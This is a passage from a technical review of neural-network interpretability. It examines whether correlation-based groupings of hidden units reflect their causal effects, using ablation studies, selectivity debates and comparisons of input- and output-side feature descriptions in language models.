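The 2024 experiments also tested whether the weak signal had an effect. The researchers calculated the average difference in activities between examples where the hard answer was 1 and examples where it was 0, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could reverse the network's hard answer on every test example, and the easy answer stayed the same unless the change was very large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller change than reversing the easy one. A signal with little variance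 can therefore have a large effect for its size, because later weights amplify it.

Rare signals are also weak. Features present in only 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, again with perfect accuracy. In an extreme case, a unit in the digit network might be active on only 20 of the 5,000 images, all of them unusual 6s that the network would get wrong without it. If the scores are otherwise perfect, the unit's correlation would be 0.19 with the score for "6" and about −0.02 with each of the other nine scores. By Watanabe's standard for Cluster 12, this unit would have no significant effect, though the network needs it to classify 4 per cent of the 6s correctly.

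This pattern doesn't always hold. In one experiment with images, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly, while residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape more strongly. So we can't correct a profile by assuming that the harder feature is the weaker one. We also can't assume that every weak signal matters. Lampinen and colleagues point out that much of the variation in a network is noise with no effect on its behaviour, so a method that ignored the size of a signal would introduce a bias of its own.

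### The claim about Cluster 12

The correlations don't support Watanabe's conclusion that Cluster 12 hardly affects the predictions, though it may be true. The cluster could contain units that cancel in the average, especially as the 108 prices dominate the alignment, or many units that each contribute a little. Also, with prices that change slowly, a cut-off of 0.2 may be no larger than the sampling error.

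Watanabe already had the numbers for a better test, because the factorization method uses the effect of holding each unit at its average. If the output were a weighted sum of the activities, holding the whole cluster at its averages could not have a larger effect than the sum of these individual effects. Small effects for every unit in Cluster 12 would have been good evidence for the claim, at least for these months.

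The correlations show that, over these data and after sign alignment, the units of Cluster 12 had on average little linear association with any of the three predictions. A small correlation is more informative when it is for a single unit. If it is below 0.2 in magnitude, a linear function of the unit's activity accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in the prediction, so a linear rule based on that unit alone would track the prediction poorly.

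## Do input-side and output-side descriptions agree?

Watanabe grouped units by their correlation profiles, which list each unit's correlations with both the inputs and the outputs. This works well if units with similar input correlations also have similar output correlations, because the same groups then fit both. Otherwise each group is a compromise between the two, and its average profile may describe one of them badly.

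The input and output halves of a unit's profile can describe different things even when grouping units by either half gives the same groups. For example, the units that are highly active on images of a 6 might be the same ones that lower the score for "7". The best evidence on whether the groupings agree comes from small digit-classification networks, while the evidence on whether a unit's two halves describe the same thing comes mostly from language models.

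### Similar inputs or similar effects

Lange and colleagues tested whether units that respond to similar inputs also have similar effects on the output. Each network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, followed by two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and ten outputs, one for each digit. They trained 270 networks, nine for each of 30 settings of three common regularisation methods: a penalty on squared weights (L2), a penalty on absolute weights (L1), and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80 per cent accuracy and analysed the remaining 249, along with 500 untrained networks with random weights.

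For every pair of units in a layer, they computed eight measures of similarity, four based on inputs and four on outputs. One input-based measure is the absolute covariance of the two activities over $K$ test images:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i^{(k)}-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j^{(k)}-\bar h_j\big)\Big|$$

One output-based measure compares the gradients of each score $y_m$ with respect to the two units' activities:

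$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial y_m^{(k)}}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_m^{(k)}}{\partial h_j}\Big|$$

This output-based measure is large if raising either unit's activity changes the same scores in the same proportions. The absolute values make mirror-image units count as alike, as sign alignment does. The other input-based measure compares how the two units respond to small changes in each pixel. The other output-based measure uses the second derivative of the training loss with respect to both units' activities. Each of these four measures also has a version rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which makes eight measures in total.

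In the three-unit example, where $h_1 = s + n$, $h_2 = n$, $h_3 = s + 0.5e$ and $y = h_1 - h_2$, the covariance of $h_1$ is 1 with both $h_2$ and $h_3$, so it doesn't distinguish between the two pairs. The output-based measure identifies the two units that produce $y$, because it is 1 for $h_1$ and $h_2$ but 0 for any pair that includes $h_3$.

To turn similarities into groups, Lange and colleagues maximized a quantity called modularity. They first divided all the similarities between different units by their total, so that they summed to 1. For each group $c$, let $e_c$ be the share of similarity that lies between the group's own members, and $a_c$ the share that its members have with all units, inside or outside the group. Then

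$$Q = \sum_c \big(e_c - a_c^2\big)$$

The term $a_c^2$ is the share expected inside the group by chance. If four units form two pairs and are similar only within each pair, treating the pairs as separate groups gives $Q = 0.5$, while putting all four units together gives 0. This method determines the number of groups automatically. Finding the best grouping exactly takes too much computation, so the search was approximate.

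### Agreement within families but not across them

The input-based measures usually gave similar groups to one another, as did the output-based measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give roughly the same groups. Training narrowed the gap between the families slightly. A random network already has this mismatch, so we can't attribute it to anything the networks learned about digits.

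The agreement within each family is less impressive than it sounds, because each family contains only two basic measures, each with and without rescaling. In the last hidden layer, the digit scores are weighted sums of the activities, so the gradients are the outgoing weights. For the usual classification loss, the second derivatives also depend on those weights, along with the predicted probabilities. This shared dependence on the outgoing weights may explain why the output-based groups agreed in untrained networks too.

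The input-based measures agreed with each other only after training, and only when the restraints on training were strong enough. With weak restraints, they gave largely different groups, so the mismatch in those networks isn't specific to inputs versus outputs. Maximizing modularity can also divide a layer that has no clear groups. Lange and colleagues found roughly two to six groups per layer in both trained and untrained networks. If the groups are weak, a slightly different measure can change which units are grouped together.

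Lange and colleagues report one exception to the mismatch. With a strong L1 penalty, the input-based groups agreed moderately with the output-based ones, but only when the output-based measures weren't rescaled. This exception could matter here because Watanabe also trained with an L1 penalty. But Watanabe's penalty strengths, $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$, are near the bottom of the range that Lange and colleagues tried, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. The comparison is rough because the networks differed in other ways too.

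Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only small, fully connected networks on one dataset, and that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution. They expect the mismatch to hold more widely but call for tests on larger networks and more structured data.

They also describe Watanabe's series of papers as grouping units by a combination of incoming and outgoing weights. This is true of the 2017 method, but the October 2018 paper, which they also cite, groups units by correlations. Their results therefore don't directly test the correlation profile.

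### Why the halves of a profile are harder to separate

The two halves of a correlation profile should agree with each other more than the two families of measures do, because both halves describe the same activity. Two units with identical activities have identical profiles even if only one of them affects the output, whereas the output-based measure distinguishes them.

In some networks the output half adds nothing at all. Suppose that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y_j = c_j + \sum_i \beta_{ij} x_i$. For any hidden unit, it follows that

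$$r(h_k, y_j) = \frac{1}{\text{sd}(y_j)}\sum_i \beta_{ij}\,\text{sd}(x_i)\,r(x_i, h_k)$$

We can then calculate a unit's output correlations from its input correlations without knowing its outgoing weights. In the three-unit example, $y = x_1 - x_2$, and $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1.41. The bystander $h_3$ correlates 0.63 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$, so its correlation with the output must be $1.41 \times 0.63$, or 0.89.

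Even in a nonlinear network, we can split each output into the best linear prediction from the inputs and a remainder that correlates with none of them. The output half of a unit's profile contains new information only if the unit's activity correlates with this remainder. So if the two halves seem consistent, some of that consistency follows arithmetically from the linear prediction.

Grouping units by their input halves can still give different groups from grouping them by their output halves. Many different sets of input correlations lead to the same output correlations, so units with similar output halves may have very different input halves. For example, the three broadest food-price clusters relate to the outputs in much the same way but to different months. Units with similar input halves can have different output halves only if the output is nonlinear or many small input differences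 add up.

### How the number of pixels decides the groups

When the two halves imply different groups, the input half has an advantage, because Ward's method treats all entries alike and most of them describe inputs. The size of the advantage also depends on how much the correlations vary from unit to unit. If the input correlations in the digit network have a standard deviation of 0.2 across units and the output correlations have one of 0.3, the input half still accounts for 90 per cent of the total variation. For the halves to count equally, the output correlations would have to vary 4.4 times as much as the input correlations in the digit network, and six times as much in the food-price network.

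A small example shows how this can change the groups. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be independent inputs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Four hidden units compute

$$h_1 = a + bc, \quad h_2 = a - bc, \quad h_3 = d + bc, \quad h_4 = d - bc$$

and the output is $y = (h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - h_4)/4 = bc$. Their profiles are:

| Hidden unit | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
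| $h_2$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $h_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The input half of the profiles pairs $h_1$ with $h_2$, and the output half pairs $h_1$ with $h_3$. Over the whole profiles, $h_1$ is at squared distance 2 from $h_2$ but only 1 from $h_3$, so Ward's method groups the units by their outputs. If $a$ and $d$ each fill three identical pixels instead of one, the squared distance between $h_1$ and $h_3$ rises to 3, and Ward's method groups the units by their inputs.

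Holding $h_1$ and $h_2$ at their averages would halve the output, which doesn't depend on $a$. But the new group of these two units has an average correlation of 0.71 with the pixels for $a$ and 0 with the output, so it seems to follow $a$ without contributing to the output. The hidden units and the output are the same as before, and only the number of pixels has changed.

Image resolution can have the same effect. Watanabe's reduced images have 19.6 pixels for each digit score. With the 784-pixel images that Lange and colleagues used, the ratio would be 78.4, so the output half would have even less influence.

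The tree of groups doesn't solve the problem. If the first large division separates units by their inputs, later divisions can separate units by their outputs only within each branch. For example, if both Cluster 1 and Cluster 3 of the food-price network contained units that mainly predict radish, no level of the tree would have a group containing all of these units and no others.

One remedy is to divide the squared distance in each half by its number of entries. In the four-unit example, this groups the units by their outputs, whether $a$ and $d$ fill one pixel or three. But it also makes three vegetable predictions count as much as 108 past prices, and there is no general reason why they should. The groups someone needs depend on whether they want to know which units share a source of information or which units support the same answer.

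It is better to group the units twice, once by their correlations with inputs and once by their correlations with outputs, and compare the results as Lange and colleagues did. Watanabe's profiles already contain the correlations this requires. For the four units, this would show both pairings, whereas a single set of groups hides one of them. It still wouldn't distinguish units that have the same activity but different effects, because that requires describing the output side with gradients or interventions.

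### Descriptions of features in language models

In language models, researchers have compared written descriptions of what activates a feature with what the feature does to the output. A feature here is usually one of the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, but it can also be a single hidden unit. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model write descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

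- the texts on which the feature is most active
- the tokens that score highest when one multiplies the feature's vector by the unembedding matrix
- the tokens whose logits change most when one fixes the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts.

Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the feature wrote one set of texts with that feature's value changed and two more sets, each with a random feature's value changed instead. A judge model then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

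The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, for autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B and for hidden units in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma features, input test | Gemma features, output test | Llama hidden units, input test | Llama hidden units, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Unembedding | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
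| Changed logits | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

The results for hidden units are the most relevant to correlation profiles. Descriptions based on activating texts were usually right about what activates a unit, but barely better than guessing at identifying its effect. Output-based descriptions did better on this output test, though still not well. This pattern didn't hold for autoencoder features in Llama-3.1 8B, where descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for those based on the unembedding and 72.0 per cent for those based on changed logits.

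Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input-based and unembedding-based descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23 per cent, the two described different aspects that made sense together. One such feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". For the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the comparison used descriptions that had passed both tests.

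In a later study, *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found less agreement. They built an automated agent that describes a feature's inputs, its effects and the connection between them. Among Gemma features with reliable descriptions of both inputs and effects, 70.7 per cent had different input and output meanings. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats but promote "cute" and "lovely". The scores depended partly on a language model's judgement. Two researchers rated the described connections for 40 features, and their pass-or-fail decisions matched the automated ones in 95.0 and 92.5 per cent of cases. This supports the descriptions of the connections more directly than the 70.7 per cent figure.

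The mismatch also depends on the layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, 2,600 from the smaller and 4,200 from the larger. For each feature, they used the unembedding to find a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens closest to its vector. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, the input score is

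$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and took the token in $\ell$ that ranked highest in the model's predictions. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is how much the amplification increases $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both. The input score counts how many of the tokens that activate a feature also appear in its list from the unembedding, so it already compares the input-side and output-side descriptions. A high input score means that the feature's vector points towards the tokens that activate it, but amplifying such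 a feature usually did little to make the model produce those tokens.

Part of the mismatch may arise because a language model predicts the next token, which usually differs from the one it has just read. One of the few features with two high scores was active on "contact", and amplifying it made the model write "lenses". A digit network has no such shift between input and output, so we can't use the percentages from language models to estimate how often input-side and output-side descriptions would differ in Watanabe's networks.

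The output score helped to predict which features could steer a model's writing towards a topic. Arad and colleagues report that, after they discarded features with low output scores, their results on AxBench, a steering benchmark, were two to three times better than those its creators had published. The filter accounts for only part of that improvement. It raised their own AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

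Current methods often treat the input and output sides separately. The labelling instructions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) distinguish input features, output features and abstract features in between. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activity is most strongly associated with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering results. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses activity only for a first selection. It keeps the 300 features with the largest increase in how often they are active on a task compared with neutral text, then holds each at a set value and discards those that hardly change the model's output probabilities.

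## What happens when the groups are removed?

Watanabe didn't remove the groups formed from correlation profiles, but Hod and colleagues removed groups formed in other ways, in networks ranging from small digit classifiers to large image models. They compared each group with random sets of units. Disabling any 20 units may harm a network, so harm alone doesn't show that those 20 belong together.

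### Comparing groups with random sets of units

Hod and colleagues treated the hidden units as a graph, linked by either their weights or their activities, and used spectral clustering, which looks for a division that cuts few links. Let $W(X_c,\bar X_c)$ be the total strength of the links from group $c$ to the rest of the graph, and $\text{vol}(X_c)$ the total strength of all the links its units have. The method approximately minimizes

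$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{W(X_c,\bar X_c)}{\text{vol}(X_c)}$$

Without the division by volume, the method could often do best by cutting off single, weakly linked units. Hod and colleagues asked for 16 groups in the smaller networks and 32 in those trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of the two kinds of link, they clustered the whole network at once and also layer by layer, so every network had four sets of groups. If a group spanned several layers, they tested its units in each layer separately.

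To remove a group, they set all the weights into and out of its units to zero. For the rest of the network, this is the same as fixing the units' activities at zero. The group's importance is the resulting drop in accuracy on test images. They also measured this drop for each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

The Fisher statistic summarizes how the real groups rank against the random ones. If group $i$ is the $k$-th most damaging of the 20, its percentile is $p_i = (k - 0.5)/20$. For $n$ groups, the statistic is

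$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

If the clustering were no better than chance, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and $F$ would average 0.98. A group that does more damage than all 19 random ones contributes 3.69 to the sum, and one that does less damage than all 19 contributes 0.03. $F$ can therefore be high even when many groups are unimportant. For example, $F$ would be 1.86 if half the groups ranked first and half ranked last.

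The effect measure also takes account of the amount of damage. If $x_i$ is the damage from removing group $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the average damage from its 19 random counterparts, then

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2x_i}{x_i+\mu_i}$$

Each term is 1 if removing the group does as much damage as the random average, 1.33 if it does twice as much, and 0.67 if it does half as much. No term can exceed 2, so a few very damaging groups can't make up for many harmless ones. If removing half the groups did 1.5 times as much damage as the random average and removing the rest did 0.5 times as much, the average damage would match that of random groups, but $E$ would be 0.93. A value slightly below 1 therefore doesn't show that removing the groups does less damage on average than removing random ones.

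Hod and colleagues applied both statistics to a second quantity, the class range, which is the largest drop in accuracy for any class minus the smallest. A group that only helps recognize 6s should have a large class range. The table gives results for fully connected MNIST networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, and for VGG-16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Links used | Clustered | Accuracy drop, $F$ | Accuracy drop, $E$ | Class range, $F$ | Class range, $E$ |
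|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | weights | whole network | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | weights | by layer | 2.05 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| MNIST | activities | whole network | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| MNIST | activities | by layer | 1.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16 | weights | whole network | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | weights | by layer | 2.15 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
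| VGG-16 | activities | whole network | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16 | activities | by layer | 1.66 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

All the Fisher statistics for accuracy drops are well above 0.98, so clustering found more groups whose removal greatly reduced accuracy than chance would. In VGG-16, removing the typical group also did more damage than removing a random one. In the MNIST networks, this was true only of the groups based on weights. A third set of networks, trained on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, had Fisher statistics between 1.15 and 1.56, but all four effect measures were below 1. So clustering is a good way to find groups to study more closely, but any particular group it returns may not be important.

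Comparing one particular group with 19 random groups also gives little evidence about that group, since a random group would outrank 19 others one time in 20. Testing a claim like Watanabe's about Cluster 12 would take many more random groups. Watanabe's groups can span several layers, so each random group would need to have the same number of units in each layer as the group being tested.

### Damage that isn't specific to a class

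The class ranges were no larger than those of random groups, and in VGG-16 they were clearly smaller. In the MNIST networks, the groups' ranks were close to chance even though the effect measures were only 0.65 to 0.70. This would happen if a few random groups had very large ranges that pulled up the average. For these networks, the results therefore show only that real groups are no more specific to a class than random ones, not that they are less specific.

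This matters for correlation profiles because Watanabe described groups by the digits whose scores they correlate with. If groups of units with similar activity typically served particular digits, removing them should have hurt recognition of some digits much more than others. The result is a reason not to assume that a group strongly correlated with "6" is a group for recognizing 6s, though it isn't a direct test, because Hod and colleagues didn't form their groups from correlation profiles.

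But a small class range doesn't rule out specialization. Hod and colleagues also trained networks on images of two digits squeezed side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the correct answer. A natural sub-task is to read the left digit. If we removed a group that did this, the network could use only the right digit, which gives no information about the last digit of the sum. Accuracy would fall about equally for all ten answers, so the class range would be small even though the group had a clear function.

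Hod and colleagues used Watanabe's method to see what the groups in these networks responded to. They computed each first-layer unit's rank correlation with every pixel, aligned the signs, and averaged the results within each group. The signs had to be aligned because otherwise two units with opposite responses to the same half of the image would have cancelled out. Almost all the groups found by clustering correlated mainly with one half, and random groups did so less clearly. This is good evidence that the input part of a profile can reveal a real division of labour. But they judged the averaged correlations by eye and don't report removing the groups, so we don't know whether the network could still use the left digit without the left-hand groups.

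Units in the same group were also excited by more similar inputs than units in random groups. For each group, Hod and colleagues used gradients to construct an image that maximized the total absolute size of its units' weighted sums, and then recorded the maximum. Groups based on activity in the CIFAR-10 networks did best, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67. But clustering by squared correlation already selects units that vary together, and one image can then excite all of them, so the results for groups based on weights are more informative. Their statistics were 1.72 and 1.90 in VGG-16, but only 1.46 and 1.00 in the CIFAR-10 networks. When Hod and colleagues ran the images through the networks, those made for real groups usually didn't lead to more confident answers than those made for random groups, so the units in a group shared input features but not classes.

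### The dispute over selective units

Researchers had already argued about whether a unit's responses predict the effect of removing it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed a class selectivity index for each unit. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes, then

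$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit with an average activity of 0.9 on images of a 6 and 0.1 on every other digit scores 0.8 on the index. A unit with 0.1 on images of a 6 and 0.9 on the rest scores only 0.05, although its correlation with the output score for "6" would be strongly negative. The index therefore misses strong negative relations to a class, which a correlation profile would include.

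Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. In convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, meaning the activities produced by applying one filter across the image. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase in error was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and might even be harmful, and warned that methods based on highly selective units may mislead.

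Their measure of damage was an average over all classes, which can hide a large effect on one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured damage for each class separately in AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

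Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing a correlation profile. They recorded, among other attributes, the correlation between a unit's activity and the network's predicted probability for each class, which is the output half of Watanabe's profile. Removing a unit with a higher maximum correlation did more damage to the class it affected most, but tended to reduce overall accuracy less. So a high output correlation was a sign that a unit contributed mainly to a few classes, not that the network as a whole depended on it. The total absolute size of a unit's weights was a better predictor of overall damage.

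This comparison relates the size of the highest correlation to the size of the worst damage, but the two may concern different classes. In a later review of the results, Leavitt and Morcos note that the class that suffered wasn't always the one the unit was selective for. A correlation profile can therefore suggest that removing a unit will hurt some class without reliably identifying which one.

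Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sets. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever unit lowered its accuracy most. The first five removals lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points on average and the first ten by more than 40, while removing random sets had almost no effect. This contrast is partly due to choosing the units for the damage they caused. Hod and colleagues formed their groups without looking at damage, so their comparison with random sets is fairer. The two results on classes are compatible. If single units tend to affect a few classes each, random groups of them will also affect some classes more than others, so real groups can have clear class effects that are no larger than those of random groups.

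### Layers, and selectivity during training

Removing one unit at a time can also miss a property that many units share, so Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed units cumulatively in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They ranked the units by how much information each one's activity gave about the class, then removed them starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking.

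In an MNIST network, removing the units ranked least informative across all layers did more damage than removing random ones, which seemed to confirm Morcos and colleagues' result. Within individual layers, the relation reversed, and removing the most informative units generally did the most damage. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because first-layer units are individually uninformative about the class, but later layers depend on them to build more informative signals. Suppose two first-layer units have informativeness scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points respectively. Two second-layer units have scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, the higher-scoring unit matters more, but over all four units the rank correlation between score and damage is −0.6.

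Amjad and colleagues argue that this resolves the conflict with the earlier result, but it does so only partly, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive relation. The two teams used different kinds of network and different ways of removing units. In Amjad and colleagues' experiments, the relation was clear for ReLU units but weak for sigmoid units, the kind in Watanabe's networks.

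Their warning about layers still applies to correlation profiles. Watanabe compares units from different layers directly, but a first-layer unit may have small correlations with every output only because several steps of computation lie between them. Concluding that such a unit is unimportant would repeat the mistake of the combined ranking.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked instead whether networks need to learn selective units. Removing units can't answer this, because the network was trained with them. They added the average selectivity index to the training objective, with a factor that could reward or penalize it. In one network trained on small photographs in many classes, a penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. In another, trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity about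 twentyfold while losing around two points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

A network might avoid such a penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units, so that no single unit looked selective. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. Its selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. Units near the output could therefore still be selective in combination when they were much less selective individually, which is an argument for studying groups there.

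These experiments show that a network can learn the task with little selectivity in its units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. The answer may also depend on when selectivity changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

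### A processor whose workings are known

When we remove units from a trained network, we usually can't check our interpretation of the results against the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early video game console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, disabled each in turn, and recorded whether the processor could still start each of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

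Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails to start if it needs an operation that the damaged part performs. It would therefore be a mistake to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". The causal result is correct, but it doesn't show what the transistor does and probably wouldn't carry over to other games.

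Correlational methods were just as misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors weren't directly related to brightness. Jonas and Kording also used non-negative matrix factorization, the technique behind Watanabe's earlier method, to reduce the transistors' activity to six components. Some of these correlated strongly with known signals, such as the processor's clock, but this revealed little about how the processor computes.

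The analogy has limits, since engineers designed the processor and a network learns its weights from data. But the same mistake is easy to make with a digit network. If removing a group makes the network miss 6s, the group might detect closed loops. The network could still recognize 8s, which also have closed loops, if other units detect those loops well enough. Jonas and Kording suggest that removal would be more informative if the system performed only one simple operation. For a digit network, one could test the group on images that differ only in whether a loop is closed.

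### Selective units in language models

Neuroscientists find language areas in the brain by looking for regions that respond more to language than to comparison material. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this procedure to language models and identified a small set of units whose removal significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025).

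Other studies have found similar effects for grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most to a given grammatical phenomenon. Removing them reduced performance on grammaticality judgements by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. But the phenomena that engaged the same units most consistently across sentences didn't show the largest effects. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1 per cent of the units, chosen for their relation to grammatical categories, changed the category of the predicted next word 41.2 per cent of the time. Disabling the same number of random units in each layer changed it about 3.6 per cent of the time. A changed category isn't always an error, since a noun and an adjective may both be reasonable continuations.

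All these experiments suggest that activity helps to find units that matter. However, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes the conclusion that AlKhamissi and colleagues found a language network. Some units in language models have unusually large activities, and setting those to zero can disrupt the whole model. If the selection procedure picked these units, removing them would impair language along with everything else.

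Random controls don't answer this objection if they match the selected units only in number and layer. A typical random unit has a smaller activity, so setting it to zero is a smaller change. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* also compares the selected units with the least active ones, but that makes the difference in activity even larger. A better experiment would use control units whose activities are as large as those of the selected units but unrelated to language, and would also test the model on tasks that don't involve language. The controls in Hod and colleagues' experiments also match only size and layer, so part of the extra damage could occur because the groups have larger activities.

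### When removal does too little damage

A network can depend heavily on a signal and still perform well after an experimenter removes a unit that carries it. Suppose two units both copy a signal $s$, which is 1 or −1, and the network answers "yes" when $h_1 + h_2$ is positive. Each unit has a correlation of 1 with the sum. Because the units are redundant, setting one of them to zero halves the sum but changes none of the answers. Setting both to zero makes the sum zero for every input, so the network gives the same answer whatever the value of $s$. Measuring the change in the sum, rather than in accuracy, would reveal each unit's contribution.

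When two hidden units have identical activities, removing only one may do no damage, because the other still carries the signal. Grouping units by their correlation profiles helps because the two profiles are also identical. Ward's method therefore puts both units in the same group, and removing that group shows how much the network depends on the signal. If there are more than two copies, the result depends on the level of the tree, because removing a branch that contains only some of them may also do no damage.

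Redundancy can also make a group look more important than others merely because it contains duplicate units. In a layer of 100 units, a random pair contains both copies of $s$ only once in 4,950 draws, so a method that groups duplicates will almost always outperform random controls, even if the group carries only one signal. Hod and colleagues offered two arguments that this doesn't explain all their results. First, groups based on activity, which are more likely to collect duplicates, weren't reliably more important than groups based on weights. Second, they trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or a weight penalty, both of which encourage redundancy. The Fisher statistics for importance rose slightly for groups based on activity, from 1.40 and 1.56 to 1.48 and 1.76, but fell for groups based on weights, from 1.50 and 1.15 to 1.27 and 0.94. These results support their argument for groups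 based on activity but don't settle it for groups based on weights.

Amjad and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 network whose fourth hidden layer had 500 units. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network could no longer classify images, yet 100 of those were enough for full performance. Most sets of 100 units in that layer may therefore look unnecessary when removed, even if some would be sufficient on their own.

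One solution is to remove a direction instead of a unit. If $d$ is a vector of length 1, replacing the layer's activities $h$ by

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

removes whatever they have in common with $d$. For the two copies of $s$, the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ removes the signal from both at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this approach for a language model in which one unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling that unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since removing units together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A negligible effect on its own could equally mean that the model didn't use the unit.

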